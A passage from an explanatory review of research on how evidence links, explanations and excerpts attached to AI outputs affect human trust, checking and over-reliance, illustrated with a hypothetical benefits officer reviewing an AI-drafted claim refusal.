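The physicians had to rate every source, so saved effort does not easily explain those 15 lost answers. They also kept their answers in 23 of the 25 unsupported cases, which simple deference does not explain. But the researchers did not assign support at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Experiments that add and remove sources are a better test of the effect of support.

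### When following a more accurate tool is no mistake

It seems odd to accuse an officer of bias for following a tool that is right more often than she is. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards for judging such reliance, which researchers often confuse. Under the outcome standard, following the tool is appropriate only if the tool turns out to be right. Under the strategy standard, it is appropriate if the officer could expect the tool to do better than she would, even if the tool turns out to be wrong.

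Suppose an officer has to decide 100 yes-or-no claims. She would decide 80 correctly without the tool. The tool's drafts are correct for 90, and she cannot tell from what she sees which 10 are wrong.

| Policy | Correct decisions | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 80 | does not apply | does not apply |
| Follow every draft | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Reject 20 drafts at random | 74 on average | 80% | 20% |

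The objection succeeds here. The best policy has the worst possible over-reliance rate, and an officer who rejected some drafts just to show independence would do worse than if she had no tool. Similarly, in the dermatology study, the counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved with their own judgement if they had adopted all its answers. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, calls it a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone.

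The objection no longer holds once the officer can recognise the kind of case in which the tool is weak. Suppose 80 of the 100 files are routine, and the tool is right in 76 of them. The other 20 contain conflicting specialist reports, and the tool is right in only 14 of those. If the officer is 80% accurate on both kinds, she should follow the drafts in the routine files and decide the other 20 herself, which gives 76 + 16 = 92 correct decisions. Following every draft would still give 90, but she could now have avoided two of the ten errors.

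The stakes can also justify rejecting a draft that is probably right. If wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly awarding it, and the officer cannot enquire further before deciding, she should reject a drafted refusal whenever it has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

All of this assumes that someone knows how accurate the tool is on the files in question. Goddard found that studies rarely stated the reliability of the tools they tested, and accuracy on one kind of case may not predict accuracy on another. The multiple-choice dermatology questions came from public benchmarks. On open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training, the same system running on Llama 4 was right 62.2% of the time. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a physician who trusted the tool with new patients because of its multiple-choice score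 would be relying on a figure that was not measured on such patients.

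## Whether attached sources make people more trusting or more accurate

An evidence link may sway a claims officer by making a conclusion look credible, even if she never opens it. It can also help her check the conclusion, but only if she opens it. To see which effect is stronger, researchers give people answers with and without sources and measure how much they trust the answers or how often they follow them.

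### How much people trust answers with references

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each participant asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer, and a third saw five. The citations came from a Google search for pages matching the finished answer, so the model had not used them to write it. For some participants, the researchers replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions.

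The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, and five had about the same effect as one.

Ding and colleagues' results do not establish another claim in their abstract, that citations raised trust even when they were random. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they found that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, and that trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. This implies that random citations raised trust by 0.126 points. They did not test whether that small rise differs from zero, and it could easily be chance, since each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09. Their only direct comparison with uncited answers covers answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers was slightly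 lower (7.55 against 7.73), but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear why random citations would earn less trust than valid ones. Both appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). For the rest, they had no way of knowing whether a citation was random. For the checked answers to account for the whole 0.268-point gap, their ratings would have had to be nearly three points lower, but the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for cited answers. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the gap. Each person rated ten answers, and the published analysis commands treat those ratings as coming from ten different people, which makes such differences look more reliable than they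 are.

Even 9.77% is a generous estimate of checking, because hovering over a citation number shows only the page's address. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which Ding and colleagues take as support for the theory that people monitor what they do not trust. But this is only a correlation, so doubt may have led people to check, or seeing an irrelevant address may have caused the doubt.

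There is better evidence that bad references can raise trust. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. References with links raised participants' trust in an answer and their willingness to share it with a friend. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones, and the effect was larger among people with less education. The experiment measured attitudes, so it does not show whether participants would have acted on more wrong answers. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more, the opposite of what one would expect from Ding and colleagues' theory.

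However, merely seeing references may have very little effect on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included source icons, some stated how confident the chatbot was, and some did neither. Participants could not open the sources, so any effect had to come from the icons' appearance. Answers with source icons earned slightly more trust than answers with a confidence percentage, but trust often did not differ from that in the group with no indicators. The small differences between designs disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

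These results need not conflict with Li and Aral's, because even a very small effect can be statistically significant in a sample of nearly 5,000 people. More worryingly, before they learned the truth, Warren and colleagues' participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high.

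In interviews for the same project, one chatbot user said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research to reach its answer. A reader who thinks this way takes a link as evidence of faithfulness. They would have been wrong about every citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because the search came after the answer.

Ouyang and Narechania also ran a user study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students rarely hovered over or clicked on references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. All the systems offered references, so the study cannot show that references caused the satisfaction.

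### How often people follow right and wrong answers

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how often people make mistakes, which trust ratings do not show. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-option factual questions, each after seeing a response from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of explanation, and whether it had links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, though participants did not know this. They could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

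Kim and colleagues chose 12 questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Guessing would give 50%, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible to many people. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers, and the search tool Perplexity supplied the sources. Today's models would probably get few such questions wrong, but the experiment studies how people respond to a wrong answer.

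| Theta's answer | Measure | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | Followed Theta | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right | Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Right | Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
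| Wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

An explanation alone increased agreement with both right and wrong answers from Theta, so it did not help people tell which to accept. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points. The 6-point rise may be due to chance, but there is good statistical evidence that sources affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. Without sources, people followed Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and adding sources reversed this.

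The officer's draft refusal most resembles the last column because it presents findings in prose with links. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and barely changed agreement with right answers. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing the same reasoned draft with and without links, and the result favours including them.

Compared with a bare answer, though, an explanation with sources hardly reduced over-reliance (76.9% against 78.2%). It made people more confident when Theta was wrong (5.61 against 4.92), and far fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question (25.6% against 65.3%). In a benefits office, the follow-up question might be a call to the claimant's doctor, so a well-referenced draft could lead an officer to end an enquiry early even if it did not make the officer more likely to agree at first.

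In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, one statement contradicted another. For instance, the explanation for the Brazil question began with "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People followed Theta in 69.7% of cases when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The inconsistencies arose by accident in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

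### When adding an explanation improves accuracy

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources made participants more accurate when Theta was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With sources alone, participants answered correctly 73.4% of the time when Theta was right and 31.8% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation as well, the figures were 79.9% and 23.1%, a gain of 6.5 points and a loss of 8.7 points.

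If *p* is the share of the tool's answers that are right, overall accuracy is:

- Sources only: 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)
- Sources and explanation: 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*)

The explanation raises overall accuracy when 6.5*p* is greater than 8.7(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than 8.7 ÷ 15.2, about 57%.

| Tool's answers that are right | Sources only | Sources and explanation | Following every answer |
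|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 57% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 57% |
| 75% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 75% |
| 90% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

On these figures, most current tools would do better with an explanation. But the table is unreliable as a forecast, as its last column shows. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, it implies that people with sources and an explanation would reach only 74.2%, far below the 90% they would get by following every answer. The calculation assumes that people would treat a very accurate tool just as they treated Theta, which was right half the time, on questions where their own judgement was worse than guessing. People who had worked with an accurate tool for months would probably follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

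The estimate of the break-even point is also imprecise. Each condition has only 308 answers, so the 6.5-point gain and the 8.7-point loss each have a margin of error of about 7 points. The true break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 85%.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose every draft is a refusal, and wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly awarding it. The loss from the explanation then counts four times, and the break-even point rises to 34.8 ÷ 41.3, or about 84%. An agency whose tool is right 80% of the time would then do less harm by leaving the explanation out.

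### Why the sources helped in this experiment

Kim and colleagues found that all the sources in their study were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, which made checking answers against them unusually effective. For example, a reliable page on South America's population shows that Brazil has about half of it, whether the answer it accompanies is right or wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected one of Theta's answers because it conflicted with the sources.

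Another 29 participants wrote that they had treated missing sources as a reason to reject an answer. This would reduce agreement when sources were missing, so it cannot explain why people followed wrong answers less often when sources were present. It is more likely that they checked the sources, even though they opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

An earlier part of the same project supports the same conclusion. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and in 11 instances they gave a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. In seven of those instances, they had checked sources. One participant, for example, learned from a source that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. However, in 4 of the 30 instances where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

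The links in the disability draft are less likely to expose a mistake. Most of the linked passages suggest that the claimant can work, so they support the refusal even if it is wrong. Readers must also weigh evidence to decide whether the claimant can work, whereas a single figure can settle the Brazil question.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Physicians in the study often gave up right answers when wrong advice seemed to have support. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the physicians were responding to the text rather than to the publisher's reputation. A passage on the right disease or drug can therefore mislead someone who does read it. But the study had no group without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain in accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from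 seeing the question a second time.

Opening a source seems to protect people from a wrong answer when the source contradicts it, but may make them more likely to accept the answer when the source appears to support it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would test this properly. It would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. Li and Aral varied the validity of links but measured attitudes, while Kim and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions but used only good sources.

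### Source passages compared with generated explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared different kinds of evidence for people looking for a tool's mistakes. A model had extracted details from three articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had asked the model for plausible errors, so on average 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

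Participants given the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those given the full article, and they worked faster. Those given the explanations also worked faster but missed more errors, even though the model had explained why some of the wrong answers were incorrect. There were signs that the problem was worse for complex answers, such as a study's main finding.

As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, text from a source helped people catch errors, while a fluent explanation made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The agreement is useful because Kim and colleagues' participants wanted an answer to a question, while those in the later study were told to judge whether each answer was correct. Telling people to look for mistakes evidently does not remove the persuasive effect of an explanation.

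The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment had the same advantage as Kim and colleagues' sources. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Every paragraph came from an article about the Scottish study, so a search for text matching the wrong answer was unlikely to find anything that confirmed it. In a file with evidence on both sides, the same kind of search could easily return three passages that agree with a wrong finding. Irons and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people using retrieved passages worked faster than people searching the full text but missed more of the key information.

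The two experiments suggest that it is safer for an agency to show the officer what the physiotherapist wrote than to show her the tool's account of why the note justifies refusal, provided the tool selects passages fairly.

### How trust can rise while over-reliance falls

Kim and colleagues found that when Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer made participants less likely to follow it (68.2% against 78.2%) but more confident in their own final answer (5.43 against 4.92). This is partly because someone who reads a source and rejects Theta's answer has good grounds for confidence in their own.

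Average trust in a tool can rise while over-reliance on it falls, because the average combines people who open the links with people who do not. Suppose 100 officers receive the same wrong draft. Without links, they rate their trust in the tool at 7 out of 10 on average, and 80 follow the draft. With links, 75 officers open nothing but are impressed by the references. Their average trust rises to 8, and the number who follow the draft rises from 60 to 62. The other 25 open a record that contradicts the draft. Their average trust falls to 5, and the number who follow the draft falls from 20 to 8. Across all 100 officers, average trust rises from 7 to 7.25, while the number who follow the wrong draft falls from 80 to 70.

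If the record instead seems to support the wrong draft, the 25 officers who open it raise their trust to 9, and 24 of them follow the draft. Average trust is then 8.25, and 86 officers make the mistake. Trust rises in both versions, so a survey of the officers' trust would not show the agency whether the links had reduced or increased mistakes.

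## When people open the records

Opening a link takes time, and the record usually supports the finding. With a queue of claims waiting, the officer has to decide which links, if any, are worth checking.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a link pays when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the effort of opening the record and comparing it with the finding, *p* is the chance that the link is bad, *d* is the chance that a bad link changes the outcome, and *L* is the loss from a wrong outcome. *c* and *L* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

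In the invented refusal, 3 of the 14 links do not support their finding. Suppose a check takes two minutes and one bad link in ten is decisive, meaning that the officer will wrongly refuse the claim if she misses the fault and decide correctly if she finds it. Each check then has about a 2% chance (3/14 × 1/10) of preventing a wrong refusal. On average, the officer would spend about 93 minutes checking for each wrong refusal she prevents, so checking is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more harm than the loss of 93 minutes' work.

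That figure is an average over very different links. If the refusal depends on a single finding, a bad link there is certain to be decisive, and the threshold falls to about 9 minutes. A link to the claimant's address is hardly ever worth opening. An officer with little time should therefore start with the findings that the decision depends on.

Peer reviewers of scientific papers also check selectively. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers, who gave citations a low priority and differed in which ones they verified. The average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. Checking 80 citations at two minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Fang and colleagues also read the reviewer guidelines of six conferences and found that only one conference told reviewers to look up citations, without saying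 how many.

The condition leaves out one benefit of checking. An officer who is new to the tool doesn't know how often its links are bad, and she will learn this from her first few dozen checks. Those checks may therefore be worth making even if none of them would be justified on its own.

### Whose loss the officer counts

Most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the claimant. Suppose one wrong refusal in four comes back to the officer on appeal and takes her two extra hours, an average of 30 minutes per wrong refusal. Suppose also that the agency values the claimant's loss, perhaps several months without income, at 40 hours of work.

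| Loss counted | Size of the loss | Average saving per check | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's own | 30 minutes | 39 seconds | No |
| Break-even | 93 minutes | 2 minutes | Just |
| The claimant's | 2,400 minutes | 51 minutes | Yes |

An officer who counts only her own time will stop checking, although the benefit of each check to the claimant is about 25 times its cost. This can happen even if she is careful and knows that the tool is sometimes wrong. To keep her checking, the agency can give her a stronger reason to avoid wrong refusals, for instance by auditing her decisions, or make each check take less than 39 seconds.

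### How often people opened sources

In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, everyone received the same $3.75, so participants had almost nothing to lose by answering wrongly. Each of the 308 participants saw four answers with sources, and 189 never opened a source. Another 33 opened sources for one answer, 18 for two, 23 for three and 45 for all four. Those 45 people, about 15% of the sample, account for 180 of the 318 times a participant opened sources for an answer.

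Participants were no better at choosing which answers to check when the answers came with an explanation. They opened sources for 25.0% of the right answers and 22.1% of the wrong ones, compared with 28.2% and 27.9% when there was no explanation.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they had opened a source and 24.2% of cases where they had not. When it was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, about a minute longer than those who did not.

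The gap between 37.0% and 24.2% does not measure how much opening a source helped, because participants chose whether to open one. The 45 who always did so may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. Some participants may also have opened a source because they already doubted the answer. But the gap could also understate the benefit, if people opened sources mainly for questions they had no idea how to answer.

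The researchers did decide at random which answers came with sources, which allows a rough cross-check. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave 169 correct answers out of 616 with sources and about 120 out of 616 without. Those who opened the sources gave 57 correct answers out of 154. If opening sources had produced all 49 extra correct answers, these people would have given only about 8 (5%) without sources. That is far below the 19.5% that participants in general achieved without sources, so opening them probably does not explain the whole difference. Perhaps some people learned something from the web addresses alone, or chance inflated the difference.

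In 97 of the 154 cases where people opened a source for a wrong answer, they still got the question wrong. The links led to whole web pages with no passage marked, and an extra minute is not long to search up to three of them. People may also have clicked a link without reading the page. The researchers found sources for the wrong answers by asking Perplexity why those answers were correct, which may have favoured pages that emphasise whatever makes them plausible.

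People check more when someone is watching. Participants who thought aloud on a video call in the earlier part of the project opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where they could, compared with 25.8% in the online part. Some of those on the calls had asked the chatbot for the sources, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, an agency that observes its officers during a pilot is likely to see more checking than it will get afterwards.

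### Opening the right record and missing the error

The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had an easier check to make, because their on-screen drug reference had an entry for every medicine and the researchers told them to trust it over the alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses the log of what the students opened, excluding cases with interruptions.

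Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts. Every student worked under both conditions, so this is good evidence that the alerts reduced checking. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The drop with correct alerts is partly a benefit, because a correct alert spares the student a search.

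Students often made mistakes even after opening the right entry. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous prescription despite opening the entry that described the danger, compared with 35% without alerts. Of those who opened the entry for a wrongly flagged safe medicine, 45.9% still left the medicine out. The paper compares this to "looking-but-not-seeing" in aviation studies, where people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

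Students who caught the dangerous prescription had spent slightly more of their time on the reference than those who missed it (28.4% against 24.7%). As with the click data, the people being compared chose how much to check. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, also found that decision quality depended on how intensively people checked the tool's output.

These results weaken the case for checking in the disability example, which assumed that an officer who opens a bad link always notices the fault. If she notices it only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 187 minutes. Agencies that record only whether officers opened the links will overestimate how many faults those officers found.

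### How the difficulty of checking affects reliance

If people weigh the effort of checking a tool's output, they are likely to rely on the tool more when its output is harder to verify. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias even in single tasks, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where verification was complex. Many researchers had thought it occurred only when people had several tasks at once. The pattern is only suggestive, because few of the studies had tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group.

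The prescribing experiment did not find greater automation bias in complicated cases, although these had eight prescriptions instead of three and more patient details to compare with the drug entries. Students did check less thoroughly in complicated cases, spending 19.5% of their time on the reference, compared with 33.6% in simple ones. But they took about twice as long over the complicated cases, so they probably spent a similar amount of time reading the reference, spread over more medicines. Errors with wrong alerts were already so common in simple cases that they may have had little room to increase.

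Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on people who use such tools. But another analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who missed dangerous prescriptions experienced a lower load than those who caught them. This fits the view that the students who missed them chose to put in less effort, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task overwhelmed them.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that people choose whether to check an AI's suggestion. They ran five online studies in which 731 people were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the suggestion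 was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no difference in the easy ones, where solving the maze was about as quick as tracing the path. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one, so the result only partly supports their account.

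In later studies, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to match to the maze themselves. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. So people seem to respond both to how much effort checking takes and to their own stake in the result.

The easy mazes suggest doing the task without the tool, an option that the cost condition leaves out. Links save effort only in files that are too long to read. If the claimant's file takes 20 minutes to read and checking its 14 links takes 28, the officer should read the file, where she will also see the passages that the tool did not link.

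*In Search of Verifiability* argues more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares this to mathematical puzzles whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Of the 29 tests of explanations it lists, only five used explanations that let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the tool together did better than either alone. The person and the tool together also did better than either alone in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three people did as well when they saw only the tool's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but the paper's authors judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known.

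A record can let the officer verify one of the tool's findings but not its conclusion, because no single passage settles whether the claimant can work. *In Search of Verifiability* also points out that a path through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit there. Similarly, a bad link shows only that a finding lacks that support. The finding may still be true, which is one reason most bad links are not decisive.

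### Designs that make checking cheaper

The simplest improvement is to link to a passage instead of a whole document, which saved time in Irons and colleagues' experiment on threatened species. If a link opens a long medical report at its first page, the officer has to search for the relevant passage herself.

Another approach is to put the most useful passages first and let people read until they have seen enough. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose one sentence at a time, taking account of those already chosen, so that each would add new information. For instance, a reader verifying where the band behind an album was formed needs one sentence that names the band and another that says where it formed, so a second sentence naming the band would add nothing.

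Each ranking's score is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of unnecessary sentences a reader would see before having enough to check the claim). A perfect ranking scores 1, and one unnecessary sentence reduces the score to 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 0.75 when it chose sentences one at a time and 0.69 when it ranked them all at once. The score was 0.94 for claims that needed only one sentence, but 0.51 for those that needed three or more, which are the hardest to check.

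Five computer science students then used the ranking to verify a total of 100 claims. They also tried a system that showed a fixed selection of sentences.

| Result | Ranked evidence | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the 20-point gain came from a fall in undecided cases, and wrong verdicts were rare with both systems. Students with the ranking could keep reading, while those with the fixed selection could not ask for more evidence, so the ranking's advantage may have come as much from the extra evidence as from its order. Alt and colleagues also left out claims that the evidence could not settle, and checked samples to confirm that the evidence did not conflict. Evidence in the disability file can conflict, and an officer who stopped after three passages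 in favour of refusal might think she had seen enough when the fourth would have changed her mind.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tried to make it easy to look further into the evidence. In their design, clicking on a cited sentence splits it into separate claims. Each claim has a bar showing how many excerpts support or contradict it, and whether the evidence in them is original or cited from other work. The reader can open an excerpt highlighted in its source paper and expand its citations to reach the work behind it. The excerpts come from all the sources cited in the answer, so they may include contrary evidence that the source cited for a sentence does not mention.

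Fifteen students, nearly all doctoral or medical, spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with unfolding citations and ten minutes on another with a chat tool that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool had been used for each. The average grade was 4.00 with the unfolding citations and 2.87 with the chat tool. The students also remembered more of the evidence with the unfolding citations (51.3% against 17.3%), but the researchers had drawn the test items from those citations, which favoured that design.

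The students were instructed to review the evidence and could open contrary excerpts with a click. All 15 looked at excerpts that directly supported the claim, but only seven selected those that directly contradicted it.

The people in all three experiments were there to check something, so the results show how well different designs serve someone who has already decided to check. They don't show whether the designs would persuade any of the 189 people who never opened a source in Kim and colleagues' experiment to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their participants only had to find the exit and could ignore the path. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that attempts to reduce over-reliance, including by encouraging people to verify, had had little success.

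### Whether a short excerpt hides its context

An excerpt is quick to check partly because it leaves things out. For example, an excerpt from the 1980 letter on addiction could start halfway through the sentence people cite, at "the development of addiction is rare". It would be accurate and seem to support the usual claim, but it would omit the hospital setting.

How much harm this does depends on what the officer would do without the excerpt. Suppose each excerpt takes 20 seconds to check, and the excerpts expose two of the three bad links in the draft. The third looks sound unless she reads the next paragraph of the record. If she counts only her own loss, checking an excerpt saves her about 26 seconds on average, which is more than the 20 seconds it takes. She therefore checks them all and finds two bad links, whereas she would have checked none if she had to spend two minutes on each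 full record.

A careful officer would have read the full records and found all three bad links. Reading excerpts instead saves her about 23 minutes on the draft, but she misses one bad link, which has a one-in-ten chance of being decisive. Using excerpts is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal wastes less than 233 minutes, and the claimant is assumed to lose 2,400. She should keep reading the full records, at least for the findings the refusal depends on.

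The experiments give limited reassurance. Irons and colleagues found little loss of accuracy with three paragraphs, but whole paragraphs retain more context than a highlighted sentence, and the text plainly contradicted many of the errors. Alt and colleagues' answer key counts certain sentences as sufficient on their own, so their test would not detect a sentence that misleads out of context. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts an isolated excerpt as enough for simple factual questions answered from trusted sources, but a medical opinion with conditions attached does not fit that description.

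People may miss a qualification even when they see more of the text. The medical students had the complete entry for each medicine, and many still missed the warning. A direct test would use excerpts whose meaning changes in context, and vary how much of the surrounding text readers see. Neither Alt and colleagues nor Kambhamettu and colleagues did this. For a simpler first estimate, an agency could have someone read a sample of linked records in full and count the links that look sound only in the excerpt.

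## How the choice and order of evidence change the conclusion

Suppose the agency repairs the three bad links in the draft refusal, so that every citation is accurate, and the claims officer reads every linked record in full without misreading anything. She can still refuse a claim she would grant if she read the whole file, because the draft leaves out four of the five passages in the claimant's favour.

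### Weight of evidence

Let *h* be the hypothesis that the claimant can work, and let *e* be a passage in her file. The weight of evidence that *e* gives to *h* is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)]

Here P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of finding such a passage if she can work, and P(*e* | not *h*) is the probability of finding it if she cannot. The weight is positive if the passage is more likely to appear in the file of someone who can work, and negative if it is less likely. A passage that is equally likely either way, such as her address, has a weight of zero. The officer updates her view by adding the weight to the logarithm of her odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by the ratio in the brackets.

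Suppose the officer starts from even odds that the claimant can work. Suppose also that a relevant passage favours capacity for work 75% of the time if she can work and 50% of the time if she cannot. Each passage for capacity then multiplies the odds by 1.5 (75/50), and each passage against it halves them (25/50). As base-10 logarithms, these weights are about +0.18 and −0.30.

| Passages read | For capacity | Against capacity | Total weight | Odds that she can work | Probability |
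|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 7 | 5 | −0.27 | 0.53 to 1 | 35% |
| Shown by the draft | 6 | 1 | +0.76 | 5.70 to 1 | 85% |

The officer should conclude from the whole file that the claimant probably can't work. If she sees only the passages selected for the draft, she should conclude the opposite, confidently enough to refuse the claim even if she thinks a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong award. Her reasoning from the passages she sees is sound in both cases. Leaving out any three of the four missing passages that favour the claimant would have been enough to bring the probability that the claimant can't work below one half.

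The officer can add the weights only if the passages are independent of one another, both if the claimant can work and if the claimant can't. Otherwise the officer has to work out the weight of each new passage given the ones she has already read. Passages in real files often aren't independent, because doctors copy from each other's letters. If three of the six passages for capacity repeat a single physiotherapist's assessment, the two repeats add almost nothing, and the probability falls from 85% to about 72%. For the same reason, a second link to a passage she has already read has no weight, although it makes the draft look better supported.

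A subtler mistake in the 85% is to treat the seven passages as if the officer had come across them by chance, when a tool picked them. Suppose every file has 12 relevant passages, and the tool shows six for capacity and one against whenever the file contains enough of each. Of the claimants who can work, 95.4% have such a file, but so do 61.3% of those who can't. Seeing six passages against one therefore multiplies the odds that the claimant can work by only 95.4/61.3, or 1.56, and the officer should put the probability at about 61%. But she can make this correction only if she knows how the tool selects passages.

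### When people see only one side

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how people judge a claim when a tool gives them the case for one side or for both. They asked 80 people, recruited online, to each decide whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second also read ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) verdict on the claim and the reasons for it. A third read two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A fourth read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search had returned.

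| What participants saw | Correct when the one-sided explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, its readers were less accurate than people with no help. Adding the opposing argument raised accuracy from 35% to 56% in these cases, but lowered it by 14 points when the explanation was right. On these figures, the one-sided explanation leads to more correct answers overall if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and this model was right 78% of the time.

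The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out one side, because people who saw both sides also weren't shown the model's verdict. They didn't always see two real arguments either, because ChatGPT sometimes agreed with the claim it was supposed to dispute, which revealed its verdict. The percentages are also rough, since each group had only 16 people.

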